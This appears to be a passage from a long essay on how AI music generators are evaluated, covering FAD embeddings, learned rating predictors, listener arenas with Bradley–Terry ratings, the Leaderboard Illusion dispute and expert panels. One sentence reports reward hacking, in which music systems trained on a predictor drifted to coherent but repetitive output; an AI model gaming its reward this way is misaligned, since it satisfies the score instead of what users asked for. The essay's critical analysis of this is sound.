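The evidence for MAD is promising but limited. All four of the pairs it misorders involve Stable Audio Open, which it ranks first and the listeners ranked fifth. With only seven systems, a random ranking would produce a correlation at least this strong, in one direction or the other, about 7 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call the result statistically significant, but it misses the usual 5 percent threshold. Some of the errors are also minor. The listeners' ratings imply that MusicLDM would beat Stable Audio Open only 52 percent of the time, but that MusicGen Large would beat it 68 percent of the time, so reversing the second pair is a more serious error.

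The wording of the question may also favor measures of resemblance. Annotators rated how "conventionally musical" each recording was, using a form that described bad musicality as abstract, noisy or chaotic, with little resemblance to typical music. An annotator who followed these instructions would mark down a good experimental piece.

### Agreement among the annotators

To check whether annotators agreed, Huang and colleagues had two more people judge 126 of the pairs. They report that the annotators reached a majority on 88 percent of pairs for musicality and 76 percent for fidelity. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because three people who must choose between two clips always produce a majority.

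Only the ties make a failure possible. The researchers discarded tie votes and counted the pairs that still had at least two votes. If all three votes remained, at least two had to agree. If two remained, annotators voting at random would agree half the time. Let t be the share of votes that are ties. All three votes survive with probability (1 − t)³ and exactly two survive with probability 3t(1 − t)². The majority rate expected from random voting is therefore

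[(1 − t)³ + ½ × 3t(1 − t)²] / [(1 − t)³ + 3t(1 − t)²] = (1 + t/2) / (1 + 2t)

Ties made up 19 percent of the musicality votes and 25 percent of the fidelity votes. At those rates, random voting would produce a majority on about 79 percent of pairs for musicality and 75 percent for fidelity. The annotators' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.4 for musicality and 0.04 for fidelity. If ties tended to fall on the same pairs, the chance rates would be higher and kappa lower.

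The ranking of systems still has value despite the low agreement, because each system took part in 720 comparisons and random errors largely cancel over that many. But low agreement limits how well an automatic score can predict the vote on a single pair. Another annotator would be about as likely to reverse a fidelity vote as to repeat it, so no program can predict these votes reliably.

### The choice of embedding

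In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test that included commercial systems. They collected 15,600 comparisons from more than 2,500 people aged 18 to 34. For half of the questions, people chose which of two ten-second instrumental clips they preferred, and for the other half they chose which fitted a description better. The researchers then calculated FAD for twelve systems using five embeddings. One embedding comes from PANN, which, like VGGish, is a network that classifies sounds. Another comes from a version of CLAP, a network that matches sounds to written descriptions, trained partly on music. Here are the ranks of six of the systems by preference and by three versions of FAD.

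| System | Listeners | FAD with CLAP | FAD with PANN | FAD with VGGish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Udio | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stable Audio v2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| MusicGen Large | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| AudioLDM 2 Music | 11 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| AudioLDM 2 Large | 12 | 12 | 4 | 11 |

With the same clips and formula, the system listeners liked best ranked first, third or seventh depending on which network was used. Across all twelve systems, the rank correlation between the published scores and listeners' judgements is about 0.85 for CLAP, 0.57 for PANN and 0.48 for VGGish. A developer with a new system could try several networks and publish the most flattering result.

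Switching everyone to CLAP would not solve the problem, because in MusicPrefs, FAD with a version of CLAP did no better than FAD with VGGish. The two studies used different versions of CLAP and different systems. Grötschla and colleagues' systems covered a wider range of quality, and large differences are easier to rank, as with Hume's Milton and Ogilby. Without Suno and Udio, their correlation for CLAP falls from 0.85 to about 0.70. The listeners in the two studies also disagreed about Riffusion, which came last in MusicPrefs but about level with the two smaller MusicGen models in Grötschla and colleagues' study.

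Listeners in the study also preferred music from Suno and Udio to the real recordings, which came from the public MTG-Jamendo collection. A score based on distance to a reference set cannot reflect this preference, because output scores best when it matches the reference. Music that people like better than the reference can only lose points for being different.

*InvFlowFD* (2026) describes a measure that draws its score from a music generator instead of a reference set. It ranked two MusicGen-era systems and real recordings in the same order as human ratings from an earlier study, but so did FAD. Three items can be ordered in only six ways, so a random ranking would match the listeners' ranking one time in six.

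### Programs that predict ratings

The other route starts from human ratings. Researchers collect clips with scores from listeners and train a network to predict the score from the sound. The trained predictor can then rate a single new clip, which FAD cannot do, and it needs no reference set. Kader and Karmaker (2025), in *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation*, describe three of the main resources:

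- Audiobox Aesthetics, from Meta, is a predictor trained on 97,000 rated clips. It gives separate scores for production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness.
- SongEval is a collection of 2,399 complete songs with ratings by 16 professionals. Developers often use a predictor trained on it, which goes by the same name.
- MusicEval is a collection of 2,748 clips from 31 systems, with ratings by experts.

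Such predictors work well on music similar to their training data. In *MuQ-Eval*, Zhu, Chen and Li (2026) trained small networks on top of an existing music embedding, using the MusicEval ratings. Their simplest version had a rank correlation of 0.838 with experts' ratings of individual clips and 0.957 with the average ratings of systems. The second figure is higher because averaging many clips cancels errors on single ones. They also found that as few as 150 rated clips gave usable predictions, so a developer could train a predictor for one listener's taste.

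Li, Liu and Wang tested Audiobox Aesthetics on five datasets in September 2026 (*Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*). The table gives the correlation between Audiobox's enjoyment score and human judgements. The last column is for predictors that Li and colleagues built from activity inside MusicGen.

| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Audiobox enjoyment score | Features inside MusicGen |
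|---|---|---|---|
| MusicEval | Experts rating clips | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| SongEval | Experts rating songs | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| AIME | Grötschla and colleagues' survey | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Music Arena | Live votes by users of a website | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| MusicPrefs | Paid annotators comparing clips | 0.04 | 0.78 |

Audiobox's other three scores did no better on MusicPrefs. A developer would have thought Audiobox fairly reliable after testing it only on MusicEval, but useless after testing it on MusicPrefs.

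### Signals from inside a generator

MusicGen generates music by predicting the next fragment of sound from the fragments so far. Li and colleagues fed it existing clips and recorded three signals at each step. The *loss* is high when the model gave the actual next fragment a low probability, which is roughly like a listener being surprised. The *entropy* is high when the model spread its prediction over many possible continuations. The third signal comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable sounds such as a flute or a folk guitar. They then trained a small network to predict human ratings from these signals.

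A clip's average loss had almost no correlation with its ratings on MusicEval (−0.02), but the pattern of errors was more informative. In 270 clips, ratings were lower where more of the music contradicted a confident prediction (a correlation of −0.18) and higher where the model's prediction was uncertain and wrong (0.29). Li and colleagues suggest that confident errors mark audible distortion, while uncertain ones mark moments that the model could not predict but a listener accepts. These correlations are weak, but they fit an old idea in music psychology that listeners enjoy some kinds of surprise.

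The table's comparison with Audiobox favors Li and colleagues' predictor, because they trained it on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, whereas Audiobox had not been trained on any of the five. Zhu and colleagues' predictor is a fairer comparison because it was also trained on MusicEval, though it uses an ordinary audio embedding. Its rank correlation on MusicEval was 0.838, slightly above the 0.80 for Li and colleagues' predictor. Much of the latter's advantage over Audiobox may therefore come from training on the same kind of ratings it was tested on.

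A predictor can also do well on MusicPrefs by recognising which system made a clip. Most clips took part in only one comparison, so Li and colleagues gave each clip its system's overall rating plus a small adjustment for that result. A predictor using only the loss reached 0.95 on MusicPrefs, far above its 0.55 on MusicEval. The three systems that listeners liked best in MusicPrefs were all versions of MusicGen, and MusicGen's own predictions may well fit their output unusually closely. If so, part of the 0.95 reflects similarity between the models.

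### Unfamiliar music

Like Sibley's man without taste, a predictor may fail on music unlike its examples, which usually come from a few dozen systems.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*, found that this is already a problem with ordinary genres. Of the 2,399 songs in SongEval, 1,131 are pop, 67 are jazz and 16 are world music. Raters gave pop an average of 3.50 and jazz 2.44. The songs were AI-generated, so the jazz may have deserved its lower ratings. But the predictor trained on these ratings learned to associate the genre itself with low scores. When Zhang and colleagues gave it equal numbers of real recordings from ten genres, it scored pop at about 3.5 on average and jazz below 2.5, close to the averages in its training data. Recordings that sounded more like pop also tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.88 in two collections.

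These gaps could be fair, since nobody had established that the jazz recordings were as good as the pop ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the predictor's choices with people's. Between pop and classical clips, people chose pop 68 percent of the time and the predictor 81 percent. Between pop and rock, the figures were 65 and 77 percent. Over all the human comparisons, the predictor matched people's choices 68.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Retraining it to give more weight to songs it had misjudged, and to even out its errors between genres, raised this to 71.5 percent. The predictor's five scores were almost interchangeable, with every pair correlated above 0.95, so they can't show that a song has a good melody but a weak structure.

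Researchers can use genre labels to look for this kind of error, but a new style has no label and no past ratings. Lerch and colleagues note in their survey that musicians often distort sounds on purpose, which makes it hard to define damage without knowing the artist's intent. A professional producer who listened to the features that Li and colleagues had linked to low ratings described some as noise and others as dissonant violin textures. A predictor built on such features would probably give low scores to intentionally dissonant music.

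Such biases matter more when developers use a predictor as a reward. A generator trained on SongEval's scores could drift towards pop, whatever the user asked for. Modrzejewski and colleagues report a case of reward hacking in which the output of systems that accompany live musicians became coherent but repetitive. They recommend that developers who have trained on a predictor also run a listening test on the same clips, because the predictor's score is no longer independent evidence.

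Automatic scores remain useful for narrower tasks. In Huang and colleagues' artificial tests, most measures ranked clips almost perfectly by the amount of added noise. A developer can use FAD to check overnight whether a faster version of a system adds hiss, provided the network, the reference set and the number of clips stay fixed. Huang and colleagues themselves advise against replacing human evaluation with MAD.

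### Lerch's alternative to a single score

In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), Alexander Lerch, who led the survey, argues that the field should stop ranking systems by one number. Lerch lists four failures. Automatic scores often don't measure the musical qualities they are meant to measure. Competing on one score encourages developers to fit their systems to it and hides what they sacrificed. Papers use different datasets and features, so their results can't be compared. The field also has no shared process for updating the tests as systems improve. The experiments above support the first and third points in particular.

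Lerch's replacement separates the reference music, the features and the distance, so that researchers can change one without rebuilding the rest. For each genre or use, such as music for advertisements, a published profile would fix all three choices and carry a version number. Each system would get two kinds of measurement, one using features a musician can interpret, such as tempo and timbre, and one using embeddings such as CLAP or MERT. A chart would show several scores, with no overall winner. A consortium of institutions and community members would approve new profiles and retire old ones.

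This would make results easier to compare and harder to game. But if one system came closer to the reference in timbre and another in tempo, a buyer would still have to decide which matters more, just as someone has to weigh melody against playability on the jig judges' sheets. Maintaining the profiles would also mean choosing and licensing recordings for every genre and paying for the consortium's work. When a profile changed, researchers would have to rescore earlier systems to keep comparing them with new ones.

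Lerch's scheme replaces one doubtful score with six, and each would need to be validated with its own version of the MusicPrefs experiment, probably repeated for each genre. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) proposes a similar split, with separate measures for the value, novelty and surprise of a piece, but leaves the comparison with human judgements to future work.

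The consortium would also have to decide which recordings represent good jazz or good film music, and so would face Hume's problem of whose taste a standard expresses. Publishing the choice lets people object to it, which is better than using a reference set that one laboratory picked for convenience. But a system that wrote excellent jazz unlike anything in the profile would still score poorly until the consortium changed the profile.

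## Listener votes in music arenas

In an *arena*, people hear two anonymous tracks made for the same request and vote for the one they prefer. Thousands of these votes produce a ranking of systems. Every automatic score depends on somebody's earlier choice of good music, either a reference set or a collection of rated clips, but an arena does not. In *Music Arena*, Kim, Chi and colleagues (2025) describe a public arena website that opened in July 2025. They wanted to replace one-off listening studies, which are hard to compare and often cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

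### The path of one vote

The Music Arena paper includes the complete log of a vote from 26 July 2025. A user asked for a Celtic punk song with prominent vocals and lyrics about Music Arena. GPT-4o, a language model, first checks each request. It rejects those that refer to copyrighted music and works out whether the user wants singing or a particular length. The site then picks two suitable systems at random, in this case FUZZ 1.0, a commercial system from Riffusion, and ACE-Step, which anyone can download.

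ACE-Step took about 16 seconds to produce its track and FUZZ about 35, but the site delivered both tracks together so that speed could not sway the user. It also hid their lengths, which were 30 seconds for ACE-Step and 192 for FUZZ. The user played the FUZZ track for 22 seconds, the ACE-Step track for 30 and the FUZZ track again for 26, then voted for FUZZ. Voting opens once a user has heard four seconds of each track, and the user could also have chosen ACE-Step, a tie or "both are bad". After a vote, the site names the systems and offers the winning track as a download, which rewards a clear choice and probably makes ties rarer.

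The user also left comments calling the vote "a close call". They said the FUZZ track had much higher "music quality" but missed the requested style, while the ACE-Step track was "lower quality and shorter" but had lyrics they liked. The arena hid the tracks' lengths, but the user discovered that the ACE-Step track was shorter by playing it to the end. GPT-4o wrote the lyrics the user liked, as it does for all ACE-Step tracks. The ranking includes none of these details and counts the vote only as a win for FUZZ.

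### A more controlled arena

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, runs its own arena under tighter conditions, which it sets out in *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*.

| | Music Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who count | Any visitor | Private evaluators validated by the company |
| Requests | The voter's own | A curated pool, plus suggestions from users that staff have reviewed |
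| Minimum listening | 4 seconds per track | 10 seconds per track |
| Length of tracks | Varies, hidden from the voter | About 3 minutes where the system allows |
| Verdicts | A, B, tie, both bad | A or B |

Visitors can vote on the Artificial Analysis site too, but their votes no longer affect the ratings. The company adjusts each track towards the same average loudness so that a system can't win by being louder. It changes the volume of the whole track by a single amount, which preserves the contrast between quiet and loud passages. It then converts every track to the same MP3 format and removes artwork and other embedded data that might identify the maker. Songs and instrumental pieces have separate rankings. Each system has to write its own lyrics for songs, so the lyrics count towards its rating.

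### From votes to ratings

Both arenas turn votes into Bradley–Terry ratings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a positive strength and assumes that a system with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a/(a + b). If the strengths are 3 and 1, the stronger system wins three times in four. Arenas usually write a strength as 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, a scale borrowed from chess. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by 10^(R_A/400) gives

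P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads B by 100 points, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64 percent, of the votes between them. A lead of 200 points raises this to 76 percent. A program fits the ratings by searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable.

Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding a constant c to every rating changes none of them, because (R_B + c) − (R_A + c) = R_B − R_A. The votes therefore can't determine whether the leader's rating should be 1,100 or 5,100, and Artificial Analysis has to fix one system's rating by hand. On its current ranking for songs, *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, the company sets MiniMax Music 3.0 to 1,000. On its older *Instrumental Leaderboard*, which used public votes, it set Google's Lyria 2 to 1,000, and Mureka V9 led with 1,177.

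Quoting a rating without its reference point can therefore mislead. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system reached 1105 on a preliminary version of the song ranking. On the current version, 1105 would be just above the third-place rating, but the two versions may not share a reference point.

The table shows some current ratings for songs and the share of votes the formula predicts the leader would win against each rival.

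| System | Rating | Predicted share for Suno v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | – |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 52% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 56% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 61% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 63% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | 70% |
| Melodia v3 (last of 13) | 964 | 74% |

Even the system in last place should win about one vote in four against the leader. Suno launched v6 and the free v6-mini in September 2026 (Axios, *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026), and listeners barely distinguish between the two. Each system has about 3,000 votes, which leaves a margin of error of 18 points either way, so Artificial Analysis lists both as possible leaders. Since October 2026, the margins have also allowed for uncertainty in the other systems' ratings. But they cover only chance variation among similar votes, so they would be just as narrow even if a different group of listeners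 would have reversed the order.

The model also assumes that all systems can be placed on one line from worse to better, but listeners' combined preferences may not fit on one. Suppose a third of listeners rank three systems A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted ratings are all equal and the model predicts an even split for every pair, even though every listener has a clear order of preference.

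### Three ways to get 60 percent

Suppose A wins 60 percent of its votes against B. Its lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points, but we can't tell from this lead why A wins. Every listener might find the two almost equal and pick A 60 percent of the time. Or 60 percent of listeners might always pick A, while the other 40 percent always pick B. Or A might produce the better track for 60 percent of requests, with everyone who hears a given pair agreeing on which is better.

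The lead is 70 points in all three cases, so we can tell them apart only when people judge the same pair of tracks more than once. If each listener chooses at random, with a 60 percent chance of picking A, two verdicts on the same pair match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent.

| Source of the 60–40 split | One listener, same pair twice | Two listeners, same pair |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 52% match | 52% match |
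| 60% always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 100% match | 52% match |
| A's track is better for 60% of requests | 100% match | 100% match |

In the first case, A is the better choice for everybody. In the second, a company that dropped B would disappoint 40 percent of its customers every time. In the third, a developer should find out which requests B handles better.

Agreement between listeners can't separate the first two cases, however many people vote, because each request to Music Arena normally produces a new pair of tracks and only the person who made the request votes on it. The same problem affects votes on text. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page describes a collection of 128,287 comparisons of language models in which different pairs of models almost never answer the same prompt. Music Arena does give each user an anonymous code that links their votes, so researchers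 can at least check whether some users consistently favour one system.

### The case for counting votes

People write most music for others to hear, so listeners' preferences reflect a song's purpose better than its distance from a reference set does. Listeners can vote without a theory of quality. Unlike FAD, an arena lets an unfamiliar style win as soon as listeners like it. The names stay hidden, so a company's reputation doesn't influence the votes. Each person also votes before learning what anyone else thought, as Kant's argument requires.

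Music Arena makes listener votes more realistic because users judge music they requested themselves. It applies the same rules to every system and, unlike a fixed dataset such as MusicPrefs, collects new votes as new systems appear. Kim, Chi and colleagues also committed to releasing the votes every month, along with the audio where licences allow, so outsiders can check the ranking.

These are good reasons to prefer votes to an automatic score for measuring what people like, but weaker reasons to treat a rating as a measure of how good the music is. How well a rating measures quality depends on who votes, how carefully they listen and what they respond to.

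### Voters and their verdicts

Kim, Chi and colleagues expected their users to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI. Enthusiasts may tolerate faults that would bother a folk musician, or may be able to guess which system made a track from its typical sound. Artificial Analysis describes its voters only as validated private evaluators, so a reader can't tell whose taste its ratings reflect. A developer would find it harder to infiltrate a private group of voters than an open website, but the public has less chance to question the choice of voters.

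*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a little evidence on whether other people would vote the same way. The researchers trained a program to predict listeners' votes. To see how well a person could do, two of them independently judged 30 pairs of tracks from Music Arena without seeing the original votes. One matched the user's vote on 19 pairs and the other on 21, but they agreed with each other on 26.

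These figures correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.3 or 0.4 between the researchers and the original voters, and 0.7 between the two researchers. The higher figure makes it unlikely that the choice between most of these tracks was random. But the two researchers work in the same field and may have listened for the same things. The original voters had also written the requests and knew what they wanted. Kim, Lee and colleagues warn that 30 pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and nobody has repeated the test at a larger scale.

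Six automatic predictors did about as well as the two researchers, matching between 67 and 74 percent of the 1,340 votes from which those 30 pairs came. Therefore, 70 percent may be near the limit for predicting a single vote. As with MusicPrefs, such disagreement does little harm to a ranking based on many votes.

### Seconds of listening

In the logged vote, the user heard at most a quarter of the winning song. The log records how long the user listened but not jumps within a track, so it doesn't show which part they heard. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Chiang, Saito and colleagues report that users' median listening time is three times as long for the first track as for the second. Many people seem to get to know one track and then quickly check whether the other is better or worse.

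The order of the two tracks may also influence the vote. *APEX* (2026), which presents a model that predicts the popularity of AI-generated songs, collected 1,259 Music Arena votes with a clear winner. Track A won 674 and track B 585, or 53.5 percent to 46.5. If the label made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one of every 80 samples of this size. An advantage of that size is worth 25 rating points, twice the gap between Suno's v6 and v6-mini. If each system appears equally often as A and B, the advantage cancels out of the ratings, but it still adds noise to each vote.

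Artificial Analysis requires voters to hear ten seconds of each track so that votes reflect "the overall audio output and not a first impression". Ten seconds is about 6 percent of a three-minute song, and may end before the singer comes in. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tested a program rather than people, comparing its score for the first ten seconds of a track with its score for up to the first two minutes. The correlation was 0.95 for clips shorter than 30 seconds, but 0.68 for tracks longer than two minutes. At least for this program, the opening is a fair guide to a short clip but misses much of what distinguishes one full song from another.

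A single hearing also can't show how a song will wear over months, since some songs please at first but soon become tiresome, while others improve with familiarity. Voters can't tell whether a system writes nearly the same song for everyone, either. Kim, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that votes may reward quality over diversity and so make systems more alike. A developer who followed the ratings closely could end up with a system that keeps producing versions of one very likeable song.

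### Sound or composition

The MusicPrefs annotators judged sound clarity and musicality separately, but arena voters give one overall verdict. If an excellent piece with a poor recording loses to a dull tune with a polished mix, the loss counts in the rating like any other.

Like the Celtic punk fan, users seem to care more about how the music sounds than about getting what they asked for. *CMI-RewardBench* used a program's scores for musicality and for fit with the request to explain votes in Music Arena, and musicality had by far the greater influence. But musicality may simply be easier for a program to detect, a possibility Kim, Lee and colleagues raise about a similar imbalance in their own predictor. A musicality score may also reflect the quality of the recording, not only the composition.

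Results in *APEX* hint that faults in the sound affect votes. Its best predictor had some success with instrumental music but was close to guessing for songs. *APEX* suggests that generated singing contains flaws that voters notice but the predictor does not detect. Artificial Analysis matches loudness, but other differences in sound can still decide a vote.

An experiment could show how much votes depend on the recording and how much on the composition. Researchers could enter the same compositions twice, once with a clean recording and once with added noise, and measure how far the noise lowered their ratings. They could then compare that drop with the effect of moving some of the notes. Kim, Chi and colleagues propose the first half of this experiment, degrading systems with noise or delays to find out what voters respond to. Until someone runs both halves, an arena rating is best understood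 as a measure of which recordings people prefer on a short first hearing.

### Creative writing in the text Arena

Music arenas copied their design from Chatbot Arena, which began by comparing language models. A user types a request, reads two anonymous answers and votes. The site's operator, now called Arena, says it counts votes only if users cast them before seeing the models' names. Arena ranks models separately for creative writing by applying the Bradley–Terry calculation to votes on requests for stories, poems and similar work, so skill at programming doesn't help a model in that ranking.

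Arena also publishes ratings with *style control*, which adjusts for features that may win votes regardless of an answer's content. If answers much longer than their rivals win 60 percent of the time, even when the same model wrote both, length is worth 70 points, and the calculation can subtract that advantage from models that write long answers. This is similar to matching the loudness of two songs, but it is harder to justify for fiction, because length and layout are partly artistic decisions and correcting for them might remove some of what readers rightly admired.

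A three-minute song takes three minutes to hear, and a music arena can log how much of it the voter played. Votes on written stories have a further weakness, because a reader can skim a long story in seconds and vote on the opening paragraph. The story ranking therefore probably reflects how well a model writes short pieces that impress quickly more than whether it can sustain a plot.

### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

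In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. The researchers said Meta, Google and Amazon had benefited most. They argued that this practice violates the Bradley–Terry calculation's assumption that the published scores are an unbiased sample.

The bias arises even if all the versions are identical. Each rating contains random error, and the highest of several ratings is likely to be one that error has raised. For ten identical models, the best rating will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high. In the researchers' simulation, ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. They also entered models in the real arena and reported large gains from submitting only a few versions, including when the versions were identical.

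In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena, then called LMArena, objected that the 100 points came from a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

The arithmetic supports Arena on the size of the effect when there are many votes. Choosing the best of ten versions would gain 100 points only if the ratings had random errors with a standard deviation of about 65 points. The margins in Artificial Analysis's song ranking imply errors of about 9 points, so the best of ten identical systems would gain about 14. But ratings based on a few hundred votes have much larger errors. Even 14 points would be enough to reverse the order of Suno's v6 and v6-mini.

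New votes also correct only the errors that come from luck. If the versions really differ, a company learns from private testing which one voters like best, and that version keeps its advantage. The software developer Simon Willison compares this to gaming a leaderboard, and quotes the paper's count of 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. He suggests that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length do well with voters without making a model better. In music, a company could test ten mixes of the same system and keep the one that sounds most pleasing right away.

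Arena still allows private testing. Its policy of 30 April 2026 lets every developer test several versions of a model, within the limits of Arena's system. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, the model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. At least one model in every comparison must be publicly available, and in at least 20 percent of comparisons both must be. Arena has also published the history of its rankings and 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. These changes address unequal access and scores that are too high by chance. But developers still receive the results of anonymous tests privately, so the public may never learn how many versions voters rejected before a company released its best one.

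## Ratings by trained musicians and writers

Whereas almost anyone can vote in an arena after a few seconds of listening, music examiners and literary juries are small groups of qualified people who take their time. The psychologist Teresa Amabile turned this practice into a research method in 1982 and called it the *consensual assessment technique*.

### Amabile's technique

Amabile wanted to study how circumstances affect creativity, but the existing tests did not suit this purpose. As Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) recount in *Consensual Assessment*, many of these claimed to be objective but scored people by the test-maker's own idea of creativity. Amabile dropped the scoring rules and used a working definition in which a product is creative to the extent that people familiar with that kind of work independently agree that it is.

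In a typical study, participants get cardboard, glue and coloured paper shapes, and have about 15 minutes to make a collage that makes them feel silly. Ten or so artists or art students then score the collages under these conditions:

- The judges all have experience of the field, and roughly the same amount of it.
- They work alone. The researcher neither trains them nor tells them what "creative" means.
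- They rate the works against one another, not against the greatest works in the field.
- Each judge sees the works in a different random order. Otherwise they might agree only because they all became stricter at the same point.
- If the task is new, they also score technical skill and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check whether "creative" is just another word for "well made" or "likeable".

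Because judges rate each tune relative to the others in its set, a 4 in one study isn't comparable to a 4 in another, and the best tune in a weak set can get full marks. To find out whether a composing system has improved, a developer would have to mix its old and new tunes and have the same judges rate them all.

The technique works well for comparing two conditions within one set. Wong and Lim (2017), in *Mental imagery boosts music compositional creativity*, had eight children in Singapore compose two eight-bar melodies each, one starting from six letter names of notes and the other from imagining the sounds and movements of a bee, a frog or a tiger. Without anyone having to specify what a creative melody contains, six expert judges rated the animal melodies as more creative, with a high level of agreement.

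### How reliable a panel is

Researchers first check whether the judges agree. Amabile's original formula was

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' scores. The result estimates how closely this panel's average scores would match those of another panel of the same size and kind. By convention, 0.70 is acceptable.

Suppose any two judges' ratings correlate only weakly, at r = 0.2. The average rating from three judges then has a reliability of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, which is too low to pass. With ten judges it is 2/2.8, or 0.71, which passes, and with forty it is 0.91. Reliability rises because a larger panel averages out more of the judges' differences, even though any two judges agree no better than before.

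*A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), a critical review of the technique, describes a case in which 106 students and ten expert poets rated more than 200 poems. The students' reliability was 0.94 and the poets' was 0.83, but with only ten students the figure fell to 0.53. Running the formula backwards gives an average correlation of about 0.33 between two poets and 0.10 between two students. The average score from all 106 students was very stable, even though one student's rating of a poem barely predicted another's.

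The usual calculation also ignores whether some judges give higher scores overall than others. If one judge always scores two points higher than another, the two count as perfectly consistent, even though one may think the whole set is good and the other that it is poor.

Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the judges are right, because they could all make the same mistake. Hennessey and colleagues hold that reliability and validity are the same thing here "by definition", since researchers must accept that a work is creative if appropriate judges independently say so. This settles only how to use the word "creative". In one of Hennessey's own experiments, judges who had information about the artists' ages, true or false, rated collages higher than judges who had none. Reliability was high in every group, so researchers couldn't have told from it that something other than the collages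 had affected the scores.

### Who agrees about children's music

In *An Application of Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, Hickey (2001) asked which judges rate music most reliably. Five groups rated the creativity of 11 pieces by fourth and fifth graders, who were about ten years old.

| Judges | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Music theorists | 0.73 |
| Music teachers | 0.64 |
| Seventh-grade children | 0.61 |
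| Second-grade children | 0.50 |
| Composers | 0.04 |

The composers hardly agreed with one another, although they would seem to be the best qualified judges. Teachers' scores correlated with theorists' scores, and the older children's scores correlated with the younger children's, but the composers' scores had weak or negative correlations with those of every other group.

Teachers hear children's pieces every week and may share a curriculum's idea of a good one, while each composer may listen for something different. Alternatively, the pieces may all have sounded alike to professional composers. Hennessey and colleagues mention a study in which college students and their peers saw clear differences in creativity between a student's three artworks, but professional artists did not. Eleven pieces are too few to decide between these explanations. The figures also depend on how many judges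 each group had, so small gaps, such as the one between teachers and theorists, mean little.

Teachers have agreed reasonably well in other studies. Toups (2008), in *The Consensual Assessment Technique as a measure of creativity*, had three music teachers rate 34 group compositions by third-graders on 13 dimensions, and reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. Gleeson (2019), in *Measuring Creativity in Music Composition*, found that both teachers and students were highly reliable when rating pieces that 15- and 16-year-olds wrote for a British school examination. All of this music is by children and teenagers. Hickey's composers agreed badly about much simpler pieces than a generator would produce, so it would be risky to assume that a panel of composers would agree about a generator's output.

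### The Hanover melodies

In *The Creative Performance of the AI Agents ChatGPT and Google Magenta*, Schreiber, Sander and colleagues (2024) compared computer-written melodies with those of music students at a conservatoire in Hanover. Each melody continued the same opening, taken from a piece one of the researchers had written in the style of film music. One version of the opening stopped after four bars and the other after seven, on notes that allowed the melody to continue in several keys.

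The students had to write 10 to 20 notes with varied lengths and a clear climax. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 similar instructions and the opening as a list of numbers for pitch and duration, and it replied in the same form. Magenta Studio 2.0, a set of composing tools from Google, has a function for continuing melodies, so the researchers only had to choose its settings. The test used 57 melodies by students, 61 by ChatGPT and 50 by Magenta.

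The researchers played all 168 melodies with the same synthetic oboe sound and at the same loudness. In an arena, a polished recording can make up for a dull tune, but here only the notes could differ. The instructions differed slightly, however. ChatGPT could use almost three octaves and the students two, and only ChatGPT's prompt asked for a calm character.

The analysis covered 70 raters, mostly music students and other musicians. Three quarters had at least six years of musical training. Each heard 20 melodies, half of them by students, and knew that some were by AI but not which ones. They rated each melody from 1 to 5 on how convincing, how logical and meaningful, and how interesting it was, and on how much they liked it. This differs from Amabile's technique because the researchers named the qualities to rate and never asked about creativity itself.

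The students' melodies scored higher on all four. To measure the size of the difference, the researchers subtracted each rater's average mark for student melodies from their average for AI melodies, then divided the mean of these differences by their standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, the result also indicates what share of raters favoured the students.

| Quality | Effect size | Raters expected to favour the students |
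|---|---|---|
| Interesting | −1.74 | 96% |
| Logical and meaningful | −1.93 | 97% |
| Convincing | −2.11 | 98% |
| Liking | −2.23 | 99% |

These effects are very large by the standards of psychology. They mean that nearly every rater preferred the students' work on average, though some AI melodies may still have beaten some student ones.

Musical training made no detectable difference to the ratings, probably because the faults were easy to hear without it. Most of the AI melodies did not end in the key they started in, and some broke off at odd points in the bar.

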